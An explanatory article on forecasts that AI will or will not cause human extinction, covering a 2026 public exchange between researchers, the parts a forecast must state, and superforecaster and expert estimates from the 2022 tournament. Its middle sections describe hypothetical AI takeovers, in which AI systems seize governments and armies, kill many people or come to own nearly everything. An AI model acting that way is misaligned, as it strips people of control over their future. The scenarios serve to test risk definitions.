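# Forecasts that AI will not cause human extinction by a given date: what superforecasters and experts estimated

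## The claims of September 2026, and what a forecast has to state

A forecast of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) gives the chance that AI systems will cause the death of every human being by some date. Organisers of forecasting tournaments and surveys have asked superforecasters and domain experts for such forecasts. Superforecasters are people whose scored forecasts on short-run questions were unusually accurate. Domain experts take part because they know about AI or its risks, whatever their forecasting record. Scientists and company executives also offer figures in interviews and on social media, usually with less detail. It was mainly specialists who discussed these forecasts until the second week of September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and evening news programmes covered the question.

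### The exchange

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September after three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. In a post on X, quoted by Axios in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to get AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which CBS News defined in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* as AI smarter than even the sharpest human minds. The magazine Open pointed out in *‘AI could kill us all’*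 that the number was Hubinger's own and not an official Anthropic estimate.

On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the figure. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked whether he too put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, NDTV Profit reported in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Hinton said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said that it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

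The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, answered the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus (2026) wrote that AI will not kill everyone by 2030. His main reason was that nobody has shown convincingly how even a hostile superintelligence would do so.

Much of the dispute that followed was about motive. Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that some readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but hardly evidence about how likely extinction is, because sincere people can be badly wrong.

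Coxon's and Marcus's claims, read strictly, don't contradict each other. Coxon reports what his former colleagues believe, and Marcus accepts that he is well placed to know. Marcus doubts that those colleagues know much about how the world works outside their own field. Coxon also wrote "could", which fits any probability above zero. Humanity's survival to January 1, 2031 would therefore prove Marcus right without making Coxon's sentence false.

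### Five parts

For evidence to bear on a disagreement between forecasters, each has to state five things: the event, its cause, the horizon (the date by which the event must happen to count), the probability, and the conditions they assume. The four speakers varied in how fully they stated these.

| Speaker | Event | Cause | Horizon | Probability | Conditions assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Everyone killed | AI | End of the decade | None ("could") | None stated |
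| Hubinger | All humans killed | AI; in a follow-up, superintelligence | The next decade | Above 10%, no upper limit | None stated |
| Hinton | All humans killed (Derbyshire's wording) | AI | A decade (Derbyshire's wording) | 10% "not unreasonable", 1% too low | None stated |
| Marcus | All humans killed | AI | 2030 | No number ("not going to") | None stated |

The event is clear in these four statements, but other people's statements describe different events. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which is a wider and therefore likelier event. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, listed Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, a range of 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the near-certainty of the writer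 Eliezer Yudkowsky, and wrongly described them as different numbers for the same claim. Amodei's range was for a civilisational catastrophe, which some people might survive. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is conditional on somebody building superhuman AI with present methods, and it has no date.

*Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times, collected Coxon's remarks from the days after his post. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, and WIRED that a catastrophe could come in the next few years if alignment fails. He gave the 2027 date for a loss of control, so these remarks don't show that he expects human extinction next year.

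A forecast has to specify what counts as AI causing extinction, because AI could contribute to a disaster without being the obvious cause. Hinton's list of routes included cyberattacks and "very nasty" biological viruses designed by AI. If a group of people asked a model to design such a virus and then released it, one forecaster might attribute the deaths to AI and another to the group. They could then give different numbers despite having the same picture of the future. Hubinger narrowed his claim in a follow-up that the Hindustan Times carried in *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He thinks the risk from present models is low, and worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones.

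The claims had different time horizons. Coxon's was the end of the decade, then a little over four years away, while Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036. Some of the press missed this difference. Hinton's decade came from Derbyshire's question. He endorsed it in his answer, but he may well not have chosen that date, or any date, if she had asked a more open question.

The last column of the table is the barest, and it probably matters more than it looks. Hubinger's worry runs through superintelligence, so his figure must combine a view on whether superintelligence arrives in time with a view on what happens if it does. Write $E$ for extinction by 2036 and $S$ for the arrival of superintelligence by then:

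$$P(E) = P(S)\,P(E \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(E \mid \text{not } S)$$

The vertical bar means "given". Hubinger did not break his number down, so the figures here are invented. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, with negligible risk otherwise, ends up at 10%. Someone who gives it only a 10% chance of arriving by then, but agrees about the rest, ends up at 2%. These two people agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and disagree only about how soon it will arrive, though someone who saw only their totals might think they disagreed about the danger. A probability that depends on an assumption, like the 20% here, is a conditional forecast. Mistaking it for the overall probability overstates the risk when the assumption is uncertain and would raise the risk if true.

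A forecaster also has to state whether the estimate accounts for how people respond to warnings, since a warning is meant to prevent what it predicts. Hubinger does not say in his post whether his 10% allows for the chance that governments become alarmed and stop the work, or assumes that the race continues.

Compare a claim that the researcher Paul Christiano made in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that November. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance that within a year, on the current trajectory and without any slowing down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. One can quarrel over what counts as powerful enough. Otherwise the listener has very little to fill in, including the condition about slowing down. (The event is the existence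 of a capability, so the forecast could come true without anyone dying. It isn't a rival to Hubinger's number.)

### What 10% means for something that can happen only once

A 10% chance of rain is easy to understand because we can look at many days and count the wet ones. Humanity can go extinct only once, so it is unclear what a 10% chance of extinction is a tenth of.

The usual answer is that the number measures how strongly a person expects the event. Someone who gives extinction a 10% probability considers it exactly as likely as blindly drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The event doesn't have to be repeatable, and people often use such numbers for things that happen only once, such as a particular sports season. Tom's Hardware, in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, joked that Hubinger's figure was just under the odds of the New York Jets, an American football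 team, reaching the 2026 playoffs.

A degree of belief still has to obey rules. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. The chance of extinction by 2036 can't be lower than the chance by 2030, since the later period includes the earlier one. A single outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast was good, but a person's forecasts can be judged together. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen. Forecasters call this match between probabilities and outcomes calibration.

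Survival until 2036 would not refute a forecast of 10%, because that forecast also gives survival a 90% chance. Hubinger's "above 10%" is even less precise, since it covers both 11% and 60%. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, and "not going to" in ordinary speech probably doesn't mean 0%. It might mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a billion. That difference doesn't matter for many everyday purposes, but it matters a great deal for human extinction.

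The Jets comparison is imperfect because a bookmaker can use decades of results from dozens of teams to see how often a team like the Jets makes the playoffs. Hinton's complaint that nobody knows how to estimate the risk of extinction rests on the lack of any similar record, since people have never before made beings that may soon be smarter than themselves. People disagree about whether a number means much in that situation, and the main issue is how anyone could check it.

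### p(doom)

People who work on AI have for years shared personal estimates of this sort under the name p(doom), meaning the probability of extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as something of an insiders' joke and is still used loosely. People usually give a p(doom) without a time horizon, and often without clearly defining the event.

The figures vary widely. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), listed 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Amodei. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave no figure, but said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some must come from people answering different questions. Without a stated event or date, it is impossible to say how much comes from each.

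Hinton's own estimates cover different events and time periods. Late in 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. In another interview, reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave 10–20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over", which people might survive, and called it a wild guess. On Newsnight he gave a 10% chance that everyone would die within a decade. In October 2026 he gave a 10–20% chance of extinction over the coming decades, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a DoNews report on a Guardian interview.

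Over the same period Hinton came to think the danger was much closer. In September he said he used to think it was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). If these were forecasts in the full sense, one would expect so large a change to affect the probabilities for fixed dates, but his number barely moved. Hinton gave the likely explanation in October, when he answered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained that the figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton said that he wasn't predicting anything. He gives a number to convey that the risk is serious, because if somebody tells you that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, you don't get in. That seems a fair use of a number, but "10%" then means "far too high to ignore", and one shouldn't compare it with a tournament's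 estimate as if both were produced in the same way.

### Superforecasters and medians

Superforecasters, the other group in that comparison, got their name from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock collected probability judgements about world events from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living, then compared the judgements with what happened. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the average expert did little better than guessing and worse than simple rules that extend recent trends. Some experts did consistently better than others, but fame did not predict which ones.

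In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament to find out whether anyone could do better on the kinds of questions its analysts face, such as whether a given country would leave the euro by a given date or whether a certain government would fall. University teams competed over several years on roughly 500 such questions, most of which had an answer within a year. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

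Each forecast received a penalty, called a Brier score, that grew with the gap between forecast and outcome. In its simplest form, the score counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the forecast, and squares the result. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 20% gets 0.64. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. After each season the project took the top 2% or so of its volunteers, named them superforecasters, and put them to work together. On the whole they stayed near the top the following year, whereas most would have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. The project won the tournament.

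The title "superforecaster" reflects demonstrated skill at forecasting questions whose answers were months away. The title alone doesn't establish whether that skill carries over to forecasting human extinction.

When a group of such people, or of experts, answers a question, the organisers normally report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. A single extreme answer can distort the mean, or ordinary average. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 99.99%, as Yampolskiy does, the median is 1% but the mean is almost 11%. A headline might then say "experts see 11% risk", although none of the ten believes anything close to that.

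The median can also mislead. If 51 people on a panel of 100 say 0.1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0.1%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that nearly half the panel gave a far higher estimate. A careful report therefore gives the spread beside the median, often as the range that holds the middle half of the answers, which for this panel is 0.1% to 50%.

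## Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment: which event is being forecast

The main studies of AI risk covered very different events, so their medians aren't directly comparable. The events range from one that could happen without any deaths to one that would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

### The definitions

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, forecast the narrowest event, that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. A disaster with 20,000 survivors would not count. They also forecast a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years.

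These two thresholds are far apart. One critic guessed that many forecasters who answered the extinction question were picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. If so, their probabilities are too high for extinction as the organisers defined it.

The Forecasting Research Institute kept the 10% threshold for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's answers from May and June 2026. In September 2026, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models forecast events of this kind.

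In 2023 the institute had also brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. The project's paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", with numerical limits on what counts as a collapse.

The research group AI Impacts used looser wording in its survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used a much lower threshold. In this Delphi study, where participants could revise their answers after seeing what the others said, 272 experts rated 24 risks on a scale of harm published by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

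| Study | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, extinction | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 humans left | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| LEAP | More than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dead by its end | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | Extinction; or world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years; or a population below 1 million for at least a million years | 2100; a collapse has to begin by then |
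| AI Impacts survey | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None in two versions, 100 years in a third |
| MIT Delphi study, "catastrophic" level | More than 1 million deaths; or at least $100 billion in losses; or a non-lethal harm such as worldwide authoritarian lock-in | 2025–2030 |

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so reaching the economic limit in the adversarial collaboration would mean losing about 99% of it. The million-year requirement excludes any disaster from which people eventually recover, even if recovery takes far longer than civilisation has existed.

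AI Impacts left more to its respondents, who had to decide how severe disempowerment must be to resemble extinction. Someone who answered 5% might have thought that nearly all of it was extinction, or hardly any. The survey therefore can't provide an estimate for extinction alone, although Grace and colleagues present the answers under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" The event in this survey is the closest in the table to p(doom), which generally also includes permanent disempowerment, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

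These events are easy to confuse, even for professional forecasters. In its AIRO announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Dario Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction, and contrasted this with experts' 2% estimate for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The Axios article it linked to was about his p(doom), a wider category than extinction, so the rewording exaggerates his disagreement with the experts.

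Experts in the Delphi study had to choose the highest severity that any type of harm reached, so a financial crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be "catastrophic". The LEAP panel forecast a "major harm event", which required either the same financial loss or only 50 deaths. A reader who sees only the word "catastrophic" could easily picture 800 million deaths when the threshold is one million, or when no deaths are required.

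### What "caused by AI" requires

Most disasters have several causes. Lawyers first ask whether something was a factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. That test alone is too broad, since it would also count the meeting of a murderer's parents as a cause of the murder. Courts therefore also look for a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm to be considered responsible for it.

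Forecasters can also differ over whether any contribution by AI is enough for an event to count. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the event in its account of LEAP as both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related", which suggest different readings. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and treated the main non-AI routes as large risks in their own right.

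The median expert on that panel attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progresses slowly, and about two-thirds if it progresses rapidly. Some of that increase may reflect wider use of AI rather than greater danger from it. If AI systems did most of the work in laboratories and armies, almost any disaster would involve them, and a forecaster who counts every contribution would attribute it to AI.

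Forecasting AI separately from other dangers risks counting the same deaths twice. The 2022 tournament had separate forecasts for nuclear weapons, and a later survey covered engineered pathogens, but some of the tournament's teams named an AI-related nuclear war or a new pathogen among their reasons for worrying about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has separate forecasts for AI-related catastrophes, biological risk and cyber risk. An engineered pandemic might belong to two of these categories, so adding the forecasts together would not give a reliable total.

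Naming a cause can push estimates in the wrong direction. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause it. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first. But its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Different people answered each version, but Grace and colleagues found the same two medians in both 2022 and 2023, so chance is a poor explanation. Perhaps people find a specific story easier to imagine than a general one.

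*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a later test in which researchers put the general version of the question to 241 language models and asked each to choose the most likely primary cause from four categories, including competition and loss of control. But a race between companies could cause someone to lose control of an AI system, in which case the choice of primary cause is partly subjective.

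### Four test cases

In the earlier example, a small group designs a virus with a model's help and releases it. If a billion people die within two years, before vaccines stop it, the death toll is above 10% of humanity. Whether AI caused the deaths depends on whether the group could have made the virus without the model, and on whether the decision to release it makes the group, rather than the model, the proximate cause. "AI-related" describes this pandemic well, and much better than "directly caused by AI" does.

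Next, suppose that an AI early-warning system falsely reports incoming missiles, officers believe it and launch their own, and 300 million people die. Nobody wanted this war, so AI is arguably closer to being its proximate cause than it was in the pandemic. A forecaster who applies the first legal test would still have to ask whether an older system would have made the same mistake. The cause doesn't matter under the 10% definition, because 300 million deaths are too few. A larger war or a subsequent famine could pass the threshold.

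In the third case, AI systems take control of governments, armies and the economy. Fifty million people die in the fighting, and everyone else lives fairly comfortably but can never regain power.

The last case involves no violence. People gradually hand over their work and decisions to AI systems and have fewer children, and the population shrinks by 1% a year for a century, from 8 billion to about 3 billion. This could happen without a tenth of the people alive dying in any five-year period, so it might not meet the 10% definition, which counts deaths and not missing births.

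The table shows where each case counts, on the assumption that the first three happen before the study's horizon.

| Case | Fewer than 5,000 left (2022 tournament) | Over 10% dead in five years (2022 tournament, LEAP) | Existential catastrophe (2023 collaboration) | Extinction or disempowerment (AI Impacts) | 1 million deaths or $100 billion (MIT Delphi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic designed with AI help | No | Yes, if AI's help counts as a cause | No | No | Yes, if AI's help counts as a cause |
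| Nuclear war after a faulty AI warning | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the warning counts as a cause |
| AI takeover that most people survive | No | No | No | Yes, if the loss of power is severe enough | Yes |
| Decline over a century | No | No | No | Yes, if the loss of power is permanent and severe | No, the study's period ends in 2030 |

None of the four meets the tournament's definition of extinction or the 2023 definition of existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked questions closer to the slow decline. One was about a 50% drop in population within the next thousand years because of misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. Another was only about power, and participants named the year, if any, by which AI would have replaced humans as the main force that determines the future. To qualify, AI had to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people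 dominated other species in 2023. Not every participant would have considered that a bad outcome.

### The objection about takeovers

A serious objection to the 2023 definition is that it can leave out an AI takeover that most people survive. One critic, who thinks a takeover is a real possibility, expected only about a quarter of existential catastrophes from takeover to meet the definition. The critic saw little reason for the economy to collapse, since AI systems would probably make it grow enormously, and thought that whoever held power would by default keep some humans around.

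In the critic's examples, AI systems might seize power by force, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the survivors a tiny share of a vast economy. They might instead win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. Or they might kill all but a few hundred thousand people, preserve some of them in cold storage and restore the population later, which would break the million-year rule. The critic accepted that people could disagree about how bad the peaceful version is, because everyone alive today might still live a full life.

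The study's organisers replied that they had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but could not find a satisfactory rule for deciding when that had happened. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the risk.

As a check, the organisers also asked both groups for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics, compared with final medians of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. Relative to their other answers, both groups therefore saw a considerable risk of disasters that fall short of the stricter definition. But the groups were still very far apart, so the strict definition can't explain most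 of their disagreement. The check is weaker as an answer to the critic, because a takeover that kills few people or nobody doesn't meet either definition.

### What a denial of extinction leaves open

When Gary Marcus wrote that AI will not kill everyone by 2030, he denied only the most extreme of these events. The pandemic, the nuclear war and the takeover could all happen before then, and the slow decline could begin, without making him wrong. (He may think them unlikely too, but that would be a separate claim and would need its own argument.)

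Many forecasters give a low probability to extinction and a much higher one to other bad outcomes from AI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament considered an AI catastrophe by 2100 more than five times as likely as extinction, and the median LEAP superforecaster gave a 70% chance to a major harm event by 2050. Someone could consistently give a 0.1% chance to extinction this century and a 30% chance to a permanent loss of control. "AI will not cause extinction" would be a fair summary of that person's view but a poor reason to feel reassured. Alarming numbers call for the same caution, since a researcher with a p(doom) of 30% may assign nearly all of that probability to outcomes that humanity survives.

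## The 2022 tournament: what superforecasters and experts estimated

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to superforecasters and domain experts. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for funding in the summer of 2021. COVID-19 had made people think harder about pandemics, and Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*. Many people were citing the book's table of the main risks to humanity, which gave only Ord's own estimates. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that he and Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of such risks and found none.

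### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some accounts swap these two numbers, including the summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. But her table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, which is impossible if only 80 took part.

The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, and only about 30 of them worked on AI. The organisers wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert.

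Karger describes the participants as a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so this probably pushed the experts' estimates up. Karger also pointed to selection in other directions. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the risks weren't real and didn't expect to enjoy forecasting them, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters usually are.

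### Four stages

Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on matters such as AI progress. The forecasting then went in four stages:

1. Participants made their first forecasts in private, before they saw anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, discussed the questions online and revised their numbers.
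3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for revisions again.
4. Each team saw what the other teams had forecast and could revise once more.

Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at each stage, and produced more than five million words. For the persuasion part of the tournament, teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

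The organisers also set money aside to pay participants in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on the short-run questions. That wouldn't work for a question about 2100, so for the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

Hadshar's summary describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised for this reason, but according to Karger, each participant gave a personal estimate, with no reward for accuracy, and separately predicted the other participants' estimates for money. The prizes gave people a reason to think hard, but the published medians are mostly of the unrewarded personal estimates.

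### The AI estimates

The table gives the final medians. "AI experts" are the domain experts in AI only.

| Event caused by AI | Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% dead within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
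| Catastrophe (over 10% dead within five years) | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a one in a million chance of causing human extinction by 2030, and the median AI expert gave it a one in 5,000 chance. The expert estimate is 200 times higher, but it still implies a 99.98% chance that AI will not cause human extinction by that date.

The experts' and superforecasters' extinction estimates are closer for later dates when compared as a ratio, but further apart in percentage points. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, while the gap grows from about 0.02 percentage points to 1.1 and then 2.6. Karger declined to choose between the two measures because the choice depends on what the number is for. The ratio is the relevant measure for someone who multiplies the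 probability by the harm the disaster would do to decide what prevention is worth, because an eightfold error in the probability produces an eightfold error in the result, however small the probability is. The percentage-point gap is the relevant measure for someone who wants to keep total risk below a limit such as 1%.

The experts' median of 3% comes from 29 people. With so few, recruiting a slightly different group could have changed it a good deal, so it is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

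### AI beside the other dangers

The tournament's other long-run questions help in judging the AI figures. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
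| Any cause | 1% | 9.05% |

(The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament. The funders worried that a long public discussion of that subject might give somebody ideas.)

The superforecasters considered AI the most likely of these causes of extinction this century, about five times as likely as nuclear weapons. But they considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. For extinction by 2030, AI had the lowest estimate of the causes with a figure for that date. The median superforecaster gave it 0.0001%, compared with 0.0004% for asteroids and similar causes and 0.001% for nuclear weapons. This suggests that in 2022 most superforecasters thought dangerous AI wouldn't exist by the end of the decade.

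Domain experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for most of the dangers. Their median estimate by 2100 was 6% for extinction from any cause and 20% for catastrophe. These all-cause figures are easy to confuse with the AI ones. Karger himself, speaking from memory in the interview, gave 6% and 1% as the AI figures. For asteroids and similar causes, where there was a record of past events to work from, the experts' 0.004% was practically the same as the superforecasters' estimate. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts weren't generally worse with small probabilities.

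The individual causes in the extinction column add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% for any cause. These figures are consistent because medians don't have to add up and the list is incomplete, but the gap gives some idea of how rough the estimates are. Participants who were more worried about AI were also, on average, more worried about nuclear weapons and pathogens. Perhaps some people are pessimistic about everything, or perhaps the risks are linked, as they would be if AI made it easier to build a biological weapon. Karger doesn't think the data are enough to distinguish between these explanations.

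In surveys before and after the tournament, participants divided an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among various risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share each time. But when the superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar's explanation is that they considered AI underfunded relative to what others were already spending. The superforecasters did not treat their low probabilities as grounds for ignoring the danger from AI.

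### The spread

Individual accounts suggest that participants disagreed widely. One participant reported that a teammate believed extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, almost 60 times the superforecasters' median.

The confidence intervals in the tournament report show how precisely the organisers know each group's median forecast. They don't measure how unsure each forecaster felt, and they can be narrow even when many forecasters are far from the median. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that for total extinction risk by 2100, the top of the superforecasters' interval is only about twice the bottom.

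Another way to look behind the median is to split people by how well they predicted the others. Hadshar gives separate figures for the top fifth of each group at this task:

| AI extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Best predictors among superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
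| Best predictors among AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

In both groups, the participants who were best at predicting other people gave lower risks, except that the superforecasters' 2030 figure was the same. The estimates from the five experts at the bottom of the table are closer to the superforecasters' than to the other experts'. If people who are good at predicting other people also tend to be good at predicting the world, this is a reason to favour the low estimates.

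There is good reason not to rely much on this evidence. Five people is a very small sample. The superforecasters did better at predicting others' forecasts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. It's also easier to guess the view of somebody who agrees with you, so people with low estimates may have had an advantage because many of the estimates they had to predict were low. The results on short-run questions don't favor either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

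### If advanced AI arrives

The tournament's main questions did not separate doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive from doubts about whether it would kill everyone. The organisers tried to separate them in the survey afterwards by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree.

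| Estimate | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arises by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arises by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the main results because it covers only those who answered the later survey. Among these respondents, the superforecasters' figure for 2100 more than quadrupled, and the experts' tripled. A second version of the question assumed explosive economic growth by 2070, with world output in some year more than 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters again answered 1% and 3%, and the AI experts 3% and 5%. In the tournament itself, the superforecasters gave such growth only a 2–3% chance before 2100, while the AI experts gave it 25%.

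The quadrupling is plausible but less certain than it looks, because the question changed. Forecasters in the main tournament estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI. The later survey question, by Hadshar's account, was about the probability of "human extinction" and didn't mention a cause. Anyone who took that literally would have included nuclear war and every other cause. Without any assumption about AGI, the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among domain experts, exactly the same as the conditional answers. That may be a coincidence, and most people no doubt had AI in mind after a question about AGI, but the change in the question could explain some of the rise.

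The extinction estimates also fit poorly with the same people's forecasts of AI progress. Suppose extinction from AI has a 1% probability given AGI and a 0.225% probability overall. By the formula used earlier for superintelligence, the probability of AGI by 2070 can then be at most 22.5%, or the risk from AGI alone would exceed the total. Yet when the tournament asked when an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, would arrive, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Replacing human labour altogether is a harder test than that list, and group medians needn't obey a formula that binds each individual. Even so, it's hard to form a single consistent view of the future from these answers.

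### Months of debate

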